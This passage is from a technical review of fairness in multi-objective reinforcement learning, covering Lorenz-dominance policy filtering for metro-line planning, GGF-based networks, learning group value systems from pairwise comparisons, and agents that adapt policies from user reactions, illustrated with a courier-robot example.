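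The network learns by imitating its own earlier runs. The algorithm stores these runs with their returns and trains the network to predict which actions led to which returns. To find better lines, it picks one of the best stored returns, raises it by a random amount, gives the network the higher return as a target, and stores the new run.

The researchers tried stores of only 50 and 100 runs, so it matters which runs the algorithm keeps. PCN favours runs close to the current Pareto front, while LCN favours runs close to the current fair set, and both penalise near-duplicates.

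Two variants of LCN measure the distance to a single reference point instead. LCN-Redist takes the stored return with the highest total and spreads that total evenly over the groups. If the stored returns were (8, 0) and (3, 4), the reference point would be (4, 4), and the algorithm would discard (8, 0) first because it is farther away. LCN-Mean uses the average of all the returns in the fair set.

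### Results in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues compared LCN with PCN and with GPI-LS, the 2023 method of Alegre and colleagues, which learns a convex coverage set. They trained each method for at most 30,000 steps and repeated each test with five random seeds. Besides hypervolume and expected utility, they measured Sen welfare, which multiplies the total return by one minus the Gini index:

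$$\text{Sen}(\mathbf{v})=\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)\big(1-G(\mathbf{v})\big)$$

All scores in this table are normalised, and higher is better:

| Groups | Sen welfare, Xi'an: PCN | LCN | Hypervolume, Xi'an: PCN | LCN | Sen welfare, Amsterdam: PCN | LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
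| 8 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

In Xi'an, PCN's final set had fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups and more than 60 when there were ten. LCN's set stayed below ten policies throughout.

LCN should score highest on Sen welfare because that measure is a GGF, with weights in the ratio 5:3:1 for three groups. The Lorenz test therefore never discards the best policy on this measure, while part of PCN's training goes to lines that score badly on it.

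The hypervolume results are more surprising, because PCN aims for the whole Pareto front and LCN does not. PCN scored highest with up to four groups, and LCN scored highest with five or more. Michailidis and colleagues think the front becomes too large for PCN to learn. The size of the store may also have contributed, since it holds only 100 runs and the front can have more than 60 policies.

Hypervolume may also reward balance when there are many groups. With ten groups and a reference point of zero for each, a line that leaves out even one group adds no volume, however well it serves the other nine.

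GPI-LS did much worse than the other methods in Xi'an, with Sen welfare between 0.20 and 0.26. In Amsterdam with four groups, it scored 0.47, slightly more than PCN and LCN. The researchers ran it with at most six groups because it became too slow with more. In earlier experiments on large problems, GPI-LS trained for more than 200,000 steps, so the Xi'an comparison is weak evidence of what it could achieve with enough training.

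The reference points gave mixed results. With ten groups in Amsterdam, Sen welfare was 0.82 for LCN-Mean, 0.62 for plain LCN and 0.38 for LCN-Redist. In Xi'an, LCN-Redist had higher expected utility than the other versions with more than five groups, but its sets were also growing towards the size of PCN's. Scores also varied sharply with the number of groups. LCN's Sen welfare in Amsterdam was 0.45 with eight groups and 0.89 with nine, so I would not draw strong conclusions from the results for any single number of groups.

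Even LCN left a lot of inequality. With ten groups in Amsterdam, its Gini index was 0.57, compared with 0.74 for PCN. A line with ten steps probably cannot serve ten groups equally.

### The lambda parameter

A planner who finds the Lorenz test too strict can loosen it with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The test then compares

$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{u})+(1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{u})$$

where $\sigma(\mathbf{u})$ is the list of utilities sorted from lowest to highest. At $\lambda=0$ this is Lorenz dominance. At $\lambda=1$ it compares the worst-off person under one policy with the worst-off under the other, then the next worst-off, and so on.

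For the courier, C still dominates A at $\lambda=0.5$, where C's last entry is 13.2 and A's is 12.8. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.68, A's last entry is larger, so A returns to the set, which then contains all three policies. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ never removes a policy from the set, because a policy that dominates another at one value of $\lambda$ also does so at every lower value. In their metro tests, higher values of $\lambda$ gave larger sets and more hypervolume but less Sen welfare.

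Even $\lambda=1$ does not always restore the whole Pareto front. Suppose the courier had another policy with a speed of 8 and a quiet score of 2.5, which would give the shop 7.45, the office 5.25 and the resident 3.05. None of A, B and C Pareto-dominates this policy, but C's sorted utilities of 3.6, 6 and 8.4 are each higher than its 3.05, 5.25 and 7.45. No value of $\lambda$ would therefore keep the policy if C was available, although the shop would get more than twice as much from it as from C.

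### What the filter costs when preferences change

Suppose the courier robot has stored only B and C when the resident takes his day job and starts to weigh speed and quiet equally. The Lorenz vectors become:

| Policy | Worst-off person | Two worst-off people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 11 | 20.1 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 3.6 | 9.6 | 15.6 |

A now dominates the other two policies, so it is the only one in the new fair set, but the robot has discarded it. A has the highest GGF score, 5.86. Without retraining, the best the robot can do is run B, which scores 5.00.

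Keeping only the policies that are fair under people's current utilities can therefore remove policies they would want if their preferences changed. The fair set covers changes to the welfare function, but not changes to people's preferences. The Pareto front covers both, provided that nobody's utility falls when an objective improves.

When the full front is small enough to learn, a designer can avoid this drawback as with a p-mean portfolio, by storing the whole front and drawing up the shortlist only when people choose. But this would give up LCN's main advantage of not having to learn the policies it filters out.

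The loss matters less for a metro, because a city builds a line once and can't reroute it when a neighbourhood changes, whereas the courier can choose a different policy every morning. The paper's model also has one objective per group, so a change in a group's travel needs would change the rewards. The planners would then have to reassess every stored line anyway, although a larger set would give them more alternatives.

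### A network that takes fairness weights as input

Siddique and colleagues (2026) train one network to give a fair policy for each preference. They start from Envelope Q-learning but rank actions by the GGF instead of a linear utility. Each preference is a list of GGF weights in descending order, so a user can control how much the agent favours the worse-off objective but cannot choose a specific objective to favour.

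The first of three versions, F-MDQ, adds the immediate reward to the estimated future return of each action and picks the action whose total has the highest GGF. FN-MDQ also gives the network the accrued reward as input. FNS-MDQ builds on FN-MDQ by choosing actions at random, with learned probabilities.

In the paper's example for FN-MDQ, an agent has collected (10, 0) and can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With GGF weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the final totals score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is better. However, the printed update applies the GGF only to future rewards, which score 2 and 5, so the agent would choose (5, 5). This may be a misprint, since the update leaves out the accrued reward, which changes the right choice in this example.

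The three versions were tested against PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope in three simulated environments:

- In species conservation, the agent manages sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, by measures such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. The two objectives are the densities of the two species.
- In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid. Gold and gems are worth 1 each and stones 0.4.
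- In web advertising, it chooses which advertisement to show for a shop with seven products, and each product's sales are an objective.

The new methods had the highest GGF scores in all three, which is what they were trained to maximise. The table gives hypervolume, with the average number of policies in brackets:

| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Gathering (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
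| PCN | 1.81 (19.7) | 11.69 (6.0) | 10.17 (43.5) |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 (12.0) | 7.33 (43.0) | 10.44 (41.0) |
| Envelope | 2.35 (5.6) | 17.51 (19.8) | 10.55 (51.5) |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 (6.6) | 16.92 (31.3) | 10.45 (48.0) |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 (11.7) | 20.38 (33.5) | 10.51 (52.2) |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 (15.4) | 24.40 (36.1) | 10.62 (51.1) |

FNS-MDQ had the highest hypervolume in every environment, but its lead was clear only in resource gathering. In advertising, the error margins were many times larger than the gaps between the methods. Siddique and colleagues treat a large number of policies as a good sign and Michailidis and colleagues treat a small number as one, but the number of policies doesn't show whether the set contains the one somebody needs.

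Resource gathering is also an odd test of fairness, because nobody is worse off when the agent collects fewer gems than stones. It mainly shows that the algorithm can balance three objectives.

Siddique and colleagues also tested species conservation with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Envelope produced unbalanced populations, which they count as a failure, while their own methods produced more balanced ones. But the two kinds of network use the weights differently. In Envelope, (0.9, 0.1) gives one species nine times the weight of the other, so an unbalanced result may be what the user asked for. The GGF puts the weights in descending order, which makes (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) equivalent, so the fair networks achieve their balance partly by giving users less control over which species to favour.

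### Does the fairest policy lie in the convex coverage set?

Siddique and colleagues claim to prove that, for welfare functions such as the GGF, fair policies "remain in the convex coverage set". The courier's policy B has the highest GGF but lies outside this set. If the robot must keep to one policy, B is a counterexample, so the proof must contain an error.

The proof starts from the GGF as the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each assignment of the weights to people. It picks one assignment, notes that the CCS contains a best policy for that weighted sum, and observes that the same argument works for every other assignment. From this it concludes that some policy in the CCS has the highest GGF. With the courier's three stakeholders as the objectives, there are six assignments:

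| Weights (shop, office, resident) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 7.30 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 6.58 | 5.00 | 5.28 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 6.22 | 5.00 | 5.52 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 6.48 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 4.42 | 5.00 | 6.72 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 3.70 | 5.00 | 7.20 |
| Lowest score (the GGF) | 3.70 | 5.00 | 4.80 |

A scores highest in some rows and C in all the others, which is consistent with the proof. But a policy's GGF value is its lowest score across the rows, and B has the highest GGF value even though it doesn't score highest in any row. The proof shows that each assignment has a best policy in the CCS, but then wrongly assumes that the same policy is best for every assignment.

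The claim is true if the robot may mix policies, the GGF applies to average returns, and the CCS includes mixtures that tie for best. The achievable averages then form a convex set, and the average with the highest GGF lies on its edge, where it ties for best under some set of linear weights. For the courier, mixing 40% A and 60% C gives that average. With weights of about 0.54 on the shop, 0 on the office and 0.46 on the resident, A, C and this mixture all score 5.8.

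The theorem does not state these conditions, although the paper's definition of a policy allows random choice. Siddique and colleagues say that mixing deterministic policies from the CCS can be fairer than any one of them, which is consistent with the theorem only if the theorem's CCS includes the mixtures. They also acknowledge as a limitation that linear weights may miss concave parts of the Pareto front, and B lies in one of those parts.

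The error does not necessarily make their networks worse. For example, if a run is a single choice among A, B and C, F-MDQ ranks them by the GGF and picks B, even though B is outside the CCS.

The courier's best GGF depends on which set it stores and whether it may mix policies:

| Stored set | Original preferences, one policy | Original preferences, mixing allowed | After the resident's change |
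|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front (A, B, C) | 5.00 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| CCS (A, C) | 4.80 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Lorenz set (B, C) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If policies can be mixed, the Lorenz set leaves out a policy that the best mixture needs, even if nobody's preferences change. The set excludes A because C Lorenz-dominates it, but the best mixture includes A because its fast days make up for the shop's losses on the quiet days under C. Michailidis and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which suits metro planning because a city cannot have one line on 40% of days and a different one on the rest.

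## Learning objectives and value systems from people's comparisons

Designers often have neither a formula for each group's reward, which the metro planners had, nor everyone's preference weights, which the courier's engineers knew. Few people could write a reward function for safety or give quiet an exact weight of 0.4, but most can watch two runs and say which they prefer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use such comparisons to learn one reward vector for a whole society, along with a set of preference weights and a policy for each group within it.

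### Two kinds of question

Each person compares pairs of recorded runs. They judge the runs on one value at a time, such as which was quieter or which was faster, and also say which run they prefer overall. They can also answer that the two runs are equally good.

The answers about single values show what "quiet" and "fast" mean, and the overall answers show how much each value matters to that person. Overall answers alone would be ambiguous, because somebody who prefers B to C may care a lot about speed or may not think C is quieter.

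To learn from the answers, the system uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in total reward into the probability that a person prefers run $\tau$ to run $\tau'$:

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}}$$

For a question about quiet, $R$ is the run's total quiet reward. For an overall question, it is the weighted sum of all the rewards. On the courier's mixed street, the shop values A at 9.1 and C at 3.6, so the model gives a probability of 0.996 that the shop prefers A. The office values them at 5.5 and 6, so the probability that it prefers A is 0.38. Training adjusts the rewards and weights until the answers people gave become likely.

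### Sorting people into groups

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights contradict the fewest of that person's overall answers. Then it adjusts the shared rewards and the groups' weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to the answers about single values.

This can settle on a poor grouping, so the algorithm keeps several candidates and occasionally adds or removes groups at random. It also merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

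Three measures, each between 0 and 1, describe the result:

- Coherence is the share of answers about single values that agree with the shared rewards, averaged over people.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's overall answers that agree with their group's weights, again averaged over people.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. It is close to 0 if two groups are near-duplicates.

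On the mixed street, the shop ranks the policies A, B, C, the office C, A, B, and the resident C, B, A. Suppose there are two groups, one with the shop's weights and one with the resident's. The office disagrees with the shop on two of the three pairs and with the resident on one, so it joins the resident's group. Representativeness is then 0.89, because the groups' weights match eight of the nine comparisons made by the three people. Conciseness is 1, because the two groups disagree on every pair. A third group for the office would raise representativeness to 1 and lower conciseness to 1/3.

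To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for the grouping with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

This score is 0.056 for two groups and 0 for three, so three groups are better. But the score is 0 whenever everyone's answers fit perfectly, so it never penalises giving each person their own group. This may partly explain why the number of groups varied between runs.

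Adding another group doesn't always help anyone, either. The office and the resident rank the policies differently, but C is best for both. In some cases in the experiments, two groups also had different preferences but the same policy.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The groups' policies come from one network trained with Envelope Q-learning. A reward that fits people's answers about old recordings may be wrong about behaviour missing from those recordings, so the algorithm keeps collecting their answers about new runs while the policies improve.

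Both test societies are synthetic. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against proximity, which here means doing whatever it takes to save lives. Learning about the building before acting scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 for proximity, but its score for professionalism falls as the fire gets fiercer. This society has 15 simulated people, three for each of five sets of weights. In the other society, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. This one has 28 simulated people, two for each of 14 sets of weights.

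The researchers compared their method, SVSL-P, with two others. SVSL does the same grouping but learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL, an existing method, uses judgments of which run would be better under many different weights. It does not form groups, so the researchers assigned people to evenly spaced weights afterwards. The largest loss in the table is the greatest shortfall in utility of the groups' policies, for any preference weights, compared with an agent trained on the true rewards or, for the firefighters, with the known best policies. All figures are averages over ten runs, and coherence is also averaged over the values.

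| Society | Method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.859 | 0.163 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Car | SVSL | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.695 | 0.051 | 18.56 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
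| Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.839 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

In the firefighter experiment, SVSL's policies were useless even though its learned weights and rewards predicted 91.5% of people's overall answers. A run lasts at most 50 steps and no step earns less than −1, so a loss of almost 47 suggests that the agent spent nearly every step on pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building. Learned rewards can therefore predict people's answers well and still lead to bad policies.

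In the firefighter test, SVSL-P found close to the true number of groups and lost little utility, although only 47% of its groups' policies were exactly on the true Pareto front. In the car test, it merged 14 sets of weights into four to six groups. Its largest loss there was lower than PbMORL's, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The comparison with SVSL doesn't show whether asking about new runs matters more than asking many more questions. SVSL had 100 overall comparisons from each person. According to the paper's settings, SVSL-P also asked 11 firefighters about 300 pairs after every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That comes to 88,000 pairs per person, with three questions about each pair. At ten seconds a pair, each person would need about 244 hours.

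Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need fewer queries, but they claim that their questions are easier than PbMORL's because people answer only for themselves and don't have to imagine other weights. This seems right, but 88,000 pairs are still too many to be practical.

### From several groups to one robot

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not compute a system utility. That would be fine if each group had its own car, but the courier's stakeholders share one robot, so someone would still have to combine the groups' utilities. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite as an alternative, trains a single policy from clustered preferences.

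A designer who adds a welfare function must decide whether to count groups or people. On the street with nine shops and one daytime sleeper, A has the highest sum if every person counts equally. If the two groups count equally, the average weight on speed is 0.5 and C has the highest sum, so each shop gets 3.6 instead of 9.1. The method records who is in each group, so the designer can weight groups by size, but then the minority can be outvoted again.

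The learned utilities also have no fixed units, because people say which run is better but not by how much. Suppose the network doubles every quiet reward and halves everyone's weight on quiet relative to speed. Once the weights again sum to 1, the office's have changed from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.67, 0.33) and its utilities have grown by 33%. The shop's utilities have grown by 5% and the resident's by 82%. With the courier's usual weights, the GGF's choice changes from B to C, which now score 6.07 and 6.20. More comparisons of this kind would not show which version to use, because both versions rank every pair of runs exactly as the stakeholders do.

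### A separate reward model for each teacher

LEMUR, a system that Adikari and colleagues published in July 2026, learns a separate reward model for each teacher. The models share no parameters, so the teachers don't have to agree on what a value means. If the resident and the shop mean different things by "quiet", each model can reflect its own teacher's meaning.

The disadvantage is that every new stakeholder needs a new reward model. With a shared reward vector, the system would only have to learn the newcomer's weights. For the courier, that means learning a single number, because the two weights sum to 1.

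LEMUR starts with an agent that explores without any reward, looking for unfamiliar states. The teachers compare pairs of 50-step clips from this exploration, and six policies then train on the learned rewards. After each further round of questions, the system updates its reward models and recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience.

The standard version assumes the system already knows each teacher's weights over the objectives but has to learn the rewards. It also varies the weights slightly between questions. For example, it might ask the resident, whose weights are (0.1, 0.9), which clip would be better at (0.15, 0.85). A real person would find this hard to answer. In a test on a simulated running robot, a version without these weights still learned good policies, though its returns were somewhat lower and varied more.

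Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR with simulated teachers on a lunar lander, a hopping robot, the running robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. On the running robot, each teacher answered 3,900 queries by default, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. LEMUR's hypervolume on the hopping robot was 3.67 million, against 2.27 million for PbMORL. On the other three tasks, their hypervolumes were within one standard deviation of each other. On the running robot, the best policy in LEMUR's set had a GGF of 4,886, against 3,313 for the best in PbMORL's.

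LEMUR also performed well when the teachers disagreed more strongly. On the running robot, it still achieved over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities when the two teachers' weights changed from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

LEMUR returns all six policies rather than choosing a compromise, although Adikari and colleagues sometimes describe the result as an explicit one. In the main results, each teacher's score comes from the policy that serves that teacher best. Two teachers can therefore both score well from policies that they could not use at the same time.

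#### Is averaging to blame?

One baseline trained a single policy on the average of the learned rewards and made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues interpret this as support for their hypothesis that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance. But LEMUR's six policies start with evenly spaced weights over the teachers, so at least one trains on nearly the same average.

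A more likely explanation is that LEMUR's policies learn from one another's experience, which a single policy cannot do. Turning off this sharing hurt LEMUR more than removing any other component the researchers tested. In another test, they trained all six policies on the same GGF of the teachers' rewards and got returns comparable to the standard version's, so combining the rewards in advance evidently did no harm there.

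Adikari and colleagues also tried to reach a compromise by blending the parameters of two separately trained policies, a method similar to the 2024 proposal for very large models. On the running robot, a blend with 80% of the first teacher's policy scored 2,332 for that teacher, but an equal blend scored only 820. However, these policies learned from scratch, and blending may work better for fine-tuned copies of one large model.

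#### A test with two people

The only human teachers were two of the paper's authors. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 queries in under half an hour, and LEMUR learned a gait that balanced their preferences. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and the teachers knew the task and the method.

### Asking people what matters to them

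A designer can also ask people directly how much they care about each attribute, as in the PRISM dataset of 2024. This takes far less time than inferring weights from thousands of comparisons. But because PRISM's feedback is all in English and comes from online workers, a designer who uses it to group people could miss value systems that are common elsewhere.

Even with a more representative sample, a stated importance can't be used directly as a preference weight, because the appropriate weight depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose a customer says that speed matters slightly more than quiet, and an engineer records this as weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for quiet. The robot's best policy for her is then A, worth 6.4 against 5.4 for C. If the engineer measures quiet in units half as large, all the quiet scores double. With the same weights, A is now worth 6.8 and C is worth 9, so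 the robot switches to C, although neither the customer nor the street has changed.

Comparisons avoid this problem because people choose between actual runs. A designer could set initial weights from stated importance, then correct them with a few comparisons. Systems can also learn weights from people's reactions at run time, or from how often people report each objective.

### When the assumptions fail

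The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumes that people agree on what each value means, that their utilities are linear, and that a group's weights represent its members. The simulated people in the tests meet these assumptions, since they agree on the rewards, have linear utilities and come in sets with identical weights. The tests therefore give little indication of how the method would perform if real people did not meet them.

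Suppose the resident on the mixed street cares only about quiet and can't bear the faint whine of C's motor. To him, B is the quietest policy, then C, then A. A new neighbour thinks C is the quietest, but she judges each policy by the objective it does worse on, which makes B worth 5 to her, C 3 and A 1. So both rank the policies B, C, A.

No linear weights produce this ranking, because under the shared rewards, preferring B to C requires a weight on speed above 2/3, while preferring C to A requires one below 8/15. The closest fit is C, B, A, which orders two of the three pairs correctly. The algorithm would probably put both people in a group that values quiet and give them C, although both prefer B.

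The questions about single values would show that the two differ, because only the resident says that B is quieter than C. But the method can't use that information. It would need a separate quiet reward for him and a non-linear utility for her. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest both extensions for future work, along with weights that depend on context.

They defend the shared reward vector by arguing that many fields, such as medicine, have a near-consensus on what values mean. They also argue that comparing people's weights requires the values to mean the same thing to each person. This is a good argument, since it would be misleading to say that two people weigh quiet equally if they mean different things by it. LEMUR does not assume a common meaning, but it cannot be used for that comparison.

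However, coherence can be high without such a consensus. If one person in 20 disagrees with the shared meaning on every pair and the others always agree, coherence is 0.95, about what SVSL-P achieved in the firefighter test.

Representativeness can likewise be high even when a group's weights fit one member badly. If the algorithm grouped the daytime sleeper with the nine shops and used the shops' weights, it would get every one of the sleeper's preferences backwards. Representativeness would still be 0.90, almost the same as SVSL-P's 0.908 in the car test. The paper reports only averages over people, so readers can't see whether any one person scored low. A designer who uses such groups should also check how well the weights fit the worst-represented member.

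## An agent that changes policy when its user is displeased

Few people would answer thousands of comparisons before a robot starts work, and their answers would eventually go out of date. A robot could instead start with a reasonable policy, watch how people react, and switch when they seem unhappy. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an early agent of this kind in *AI apology*. The agent learns a set of policies in advance and watches its user after every action. If it has upset the user, it apologises, revises its record of what the user cares about, and selects another policy without further learning.

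### A robot, a table and a cat

The agent is a simulated robot in a living room. Its main objective is to collect some rubbish and return home, which earns it 50, minus 1 for each step. It also loses 50 on a second objective if it leaves a table out of place, and 50 on a third if it runs over a cat's tail. The researchers designed two room layouts in which the robot has to do one or the other to finish the job. The quick route displaces the table in layout A and disturbs the cat in layout B.

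The agent chooses actions by thresholded lexicographic ordering. Each objective $i$ has a threshold $T_i$, and the agent caps its estimated return $U_i$ at that threshold. It then compares the capped values

$$\min(U_i,T_i)$$

one objective at a time, in the order task, table, cat, and the first difference decides. If all three are equal, it compares the uncapped returns in the same order.

In layout B, for example, the quick route returns (47, 0, −50) for task, table and cat. A longer route spares the cat but displaces the table, and returns (35, −50, 0). With thresholds of (35, 0, 0), both routes meet the task threshold, and the agent chooses the quick route because it spares the table. If the table threshold drops to −50, both routes meet that one too, so the agent chooses the longer route because it spares the cat.

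A threshold at an objective's lowest possible return therefore switches that objective off. Each threshold is either on or off, which gives eight settings. The researchers trained the agent on all eight in turn for 4,000 episodes, then froze what it had learned. After that, an apology changed only the thresholds.

The users were simulated too. One cared about the table, one about the cat, one about both and one about neither. The agent observed the user's attitude without error, and only the robot's behaviour upset them. When a user became upset, the agent attributed this to whichever objective had just gone wrong.

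The table gives results for agents that started with all three thresholds on. The middle columns show the percentage-point change in the share of episodes with each good outcome from before the apologies to after. Accuracy means the accuracy of the apologies.

| Layout | User cares about | Task finished | Table in place | Cat undisturbed | Apologies in 100 episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
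| A | Table | −70 | +70 | +10 | 37 | 95% |
| A | Cat | −10 | +20 | +10 | 31 | 29% |
| A | Both | −70 | +80 | +10 | 37 | 41% |
| B | Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | Cat | −10 | −100 | +100 | 10 | 100% |
| B | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99% |

The agent did best in layout B with the user who cared about the cat. In each of the ten trials, it apologised once and then left the cat alone, but disturbed a table that this user didn't care about.

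In layout A, the agent usually protected the table by giving up on the rubbish. In many of these episodes, it repeated a pointless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for the agent to abandon its task when the harm is serious enough. That is reasonable when the harm is to a cat's tail, but most people would rather straighten a table themselves than have the robot stop cleaning.

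With the user in layout B who cared about both the table and the cat, the agent ran over the cat's tail in every episode and apologised every time. Its accuracy was still 99%, because accuracy measures whether the apology is right, not whether the behaviour improves. Once the task's threshold was off, the agent's own ordering ranked standing still above the quick route, since standing still harms neither the table nor the cat. The agent evidently never learned that policy in layout B, so no change of thresholds could have fixed the problem.

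The average accuracies in the paper range from 9% to 99%, but the lowest ones are misleading. For example, the table user's average in layout B is 24% because it includes zeros for six settings with no apologies. In the other two settings, accuracy was 100% and 90%.

The experiment did not test whether an apology makes anyone feel better. A later review, *AI Apology: A Critical Review of Apology in AI Systems* (2024), cites early studies in which a robot's apology helped repair trust, but repeated apologies for the same offence may not have the same effect.

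### From a reaction to new preference weights

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose a more general framework. The agent starts with a default policy, which can depend on what it knows about the user. For example, it might give a short answer to a spoken question. After each run, the agent uses signs such as facial expressions and tone of voice to judge whether its policy suits the user. In the older "review and adjust" approach, the user makes this judgment and picks a new policy by hand.

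One way to turn a reaction into a change in preference weights is the formula

$$\Delta_i=\alpha_i\,\hat\zeta\,\big(R_i^{\text{observed}}-R_i^{\text{ideal}}\big)-\tau_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the weight on objective $i$, and $\hat\zeta$ is the reaction on a scale where 0 is average and negative numbers are bad. The bracket compares the return on the objective with an ideal value. The designer sets $\alpha_i$, which controls the size of the change, and $\tau_i$, an activation threshold.

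Suppose the courier robot serves a single customer on the mixed street and starts with default weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on quiet. It runs A, which returns (10, 1), and she reacts badly, with $\hat\zeta=-1$. Let the ideals be 10 for speed and 9 for quiet, with $\alpha=0.02$ and $\tau=0$ for both. Speed has no shortfall, so its weight doesn't change. Quiet falls 8 short, so its weight rises by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are now about (0.52, 0.48). These weights make C the best policy, with a utility of 5.90 against 5.66 for A.

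As printed, $\tau_i$ doesn't work as a threshold, which would leave the weights alone unless the change was large enough. After an average reaction, $\hat\zeta$ is 0 and the formula lowers every weight by $\tau_i$. If $\tau$ is 0.05 for both objectives, one such reaction moves weights of (0.1, 0.9) to about (0.06, 0.94) after rescaling. The paper presents the formula only as an example, and suggests that the agent could instead learn by trial and error which updates lead to better reactions.

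### Jumping or stepping

Once the agent has new weights, it can calculate the utility of every stored policy and jump to the best one. If it can't rank the policies directly, it can move to the next policy along the Pareto front in the direction of the update. Harland and colleagues expect moving one policy at a time to seem more stable to the user but to take longer when a large change is needed.

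An agent that moves one policy at a time can also get stuck. From A, the next policy towards quiet is B, followed by C. For a user with the office's equal weights, A is worth 5.5, B 5 and C 6. The step to B makes things worse for them, and if they show displeasure, the agent may turn back before reaching C. Steps through mixtures of A and C avoid this problem because the average utility rises steadily from 5.5 to 6.

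The framework takes the idea of stepping from *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017), which defines steering as alternating between base policies so that the average return approaches a target. A courier with a target of (5.8, 5.8) would run policy A when its average speed score fell behind and policy C when its average quiet score did. A person could view a plot of the Pareto front and move the target while the agent was still learning, whereas the 2024 framework adjusts after learning has finished.

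*Adaptive Alignment* proposes a framework and reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole framework in 2025 or 2026. Some newer systems use similar parts:

- *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns real users' reactions to a language model into one of several training rewards. The reactions retrain the model instead of selecting a stored policy.
- *ParetoChat* (2026) helps people choose among solutions to an optimisation problem. It treats each reaction, including signs of frustration such as repeated rejections, as evidence about which part of the Pareto front they prefer.
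- In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a robot arm in their own words, and its learned reward changed after each correction. They watched it only in simulation, because some of the methods under comparison made the arm move erratically.

There is also some evidence that adapting is worthwhile. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, from the University of Michigan, reports that trust and team performance improved when a robot adapted to how its partner traded off objectives such as speed and accuracy. None of this shows that an agent can choose the right policy based only on a user's visible displeasure.

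### What a frown leaves out

A reaction may not show which objective caused it. The 2024 formula in effect raises the weight on each objective in proportion to how far it falls short of its ideal. If the courier runs B, which returns (5, 5), speed is 5 short of its ideal and quiet is 4 short. Suppose the resident, whose true weights are (0.1, 0.9), frowns because the noise woke him. With the same settings as before, the formula adds 0.10 to his weight on speed and 0.08 to his weight on quiet. After rescaling, his weight on speed has risen from 0.10 to 0.17, even though he was reacting to the noise.

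People may also frown for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot. The simulated users in the living room frowned only because of the robot, yet the agent still blamed the wrong thing in many of its apologies in layout A. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung et al., 2026) treats words, posture and facial expressions as only partial evidence of what someone feels. It adds that satisfaction depends on expectations, so someone used to A might dislike B even if their weights had not changed.

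The wording of a request can also mislead an agent. In *CAVEAT* (2026), shopping agents received requests with two equally important preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life. Of the products they had inspected, the agents bought the one that did best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

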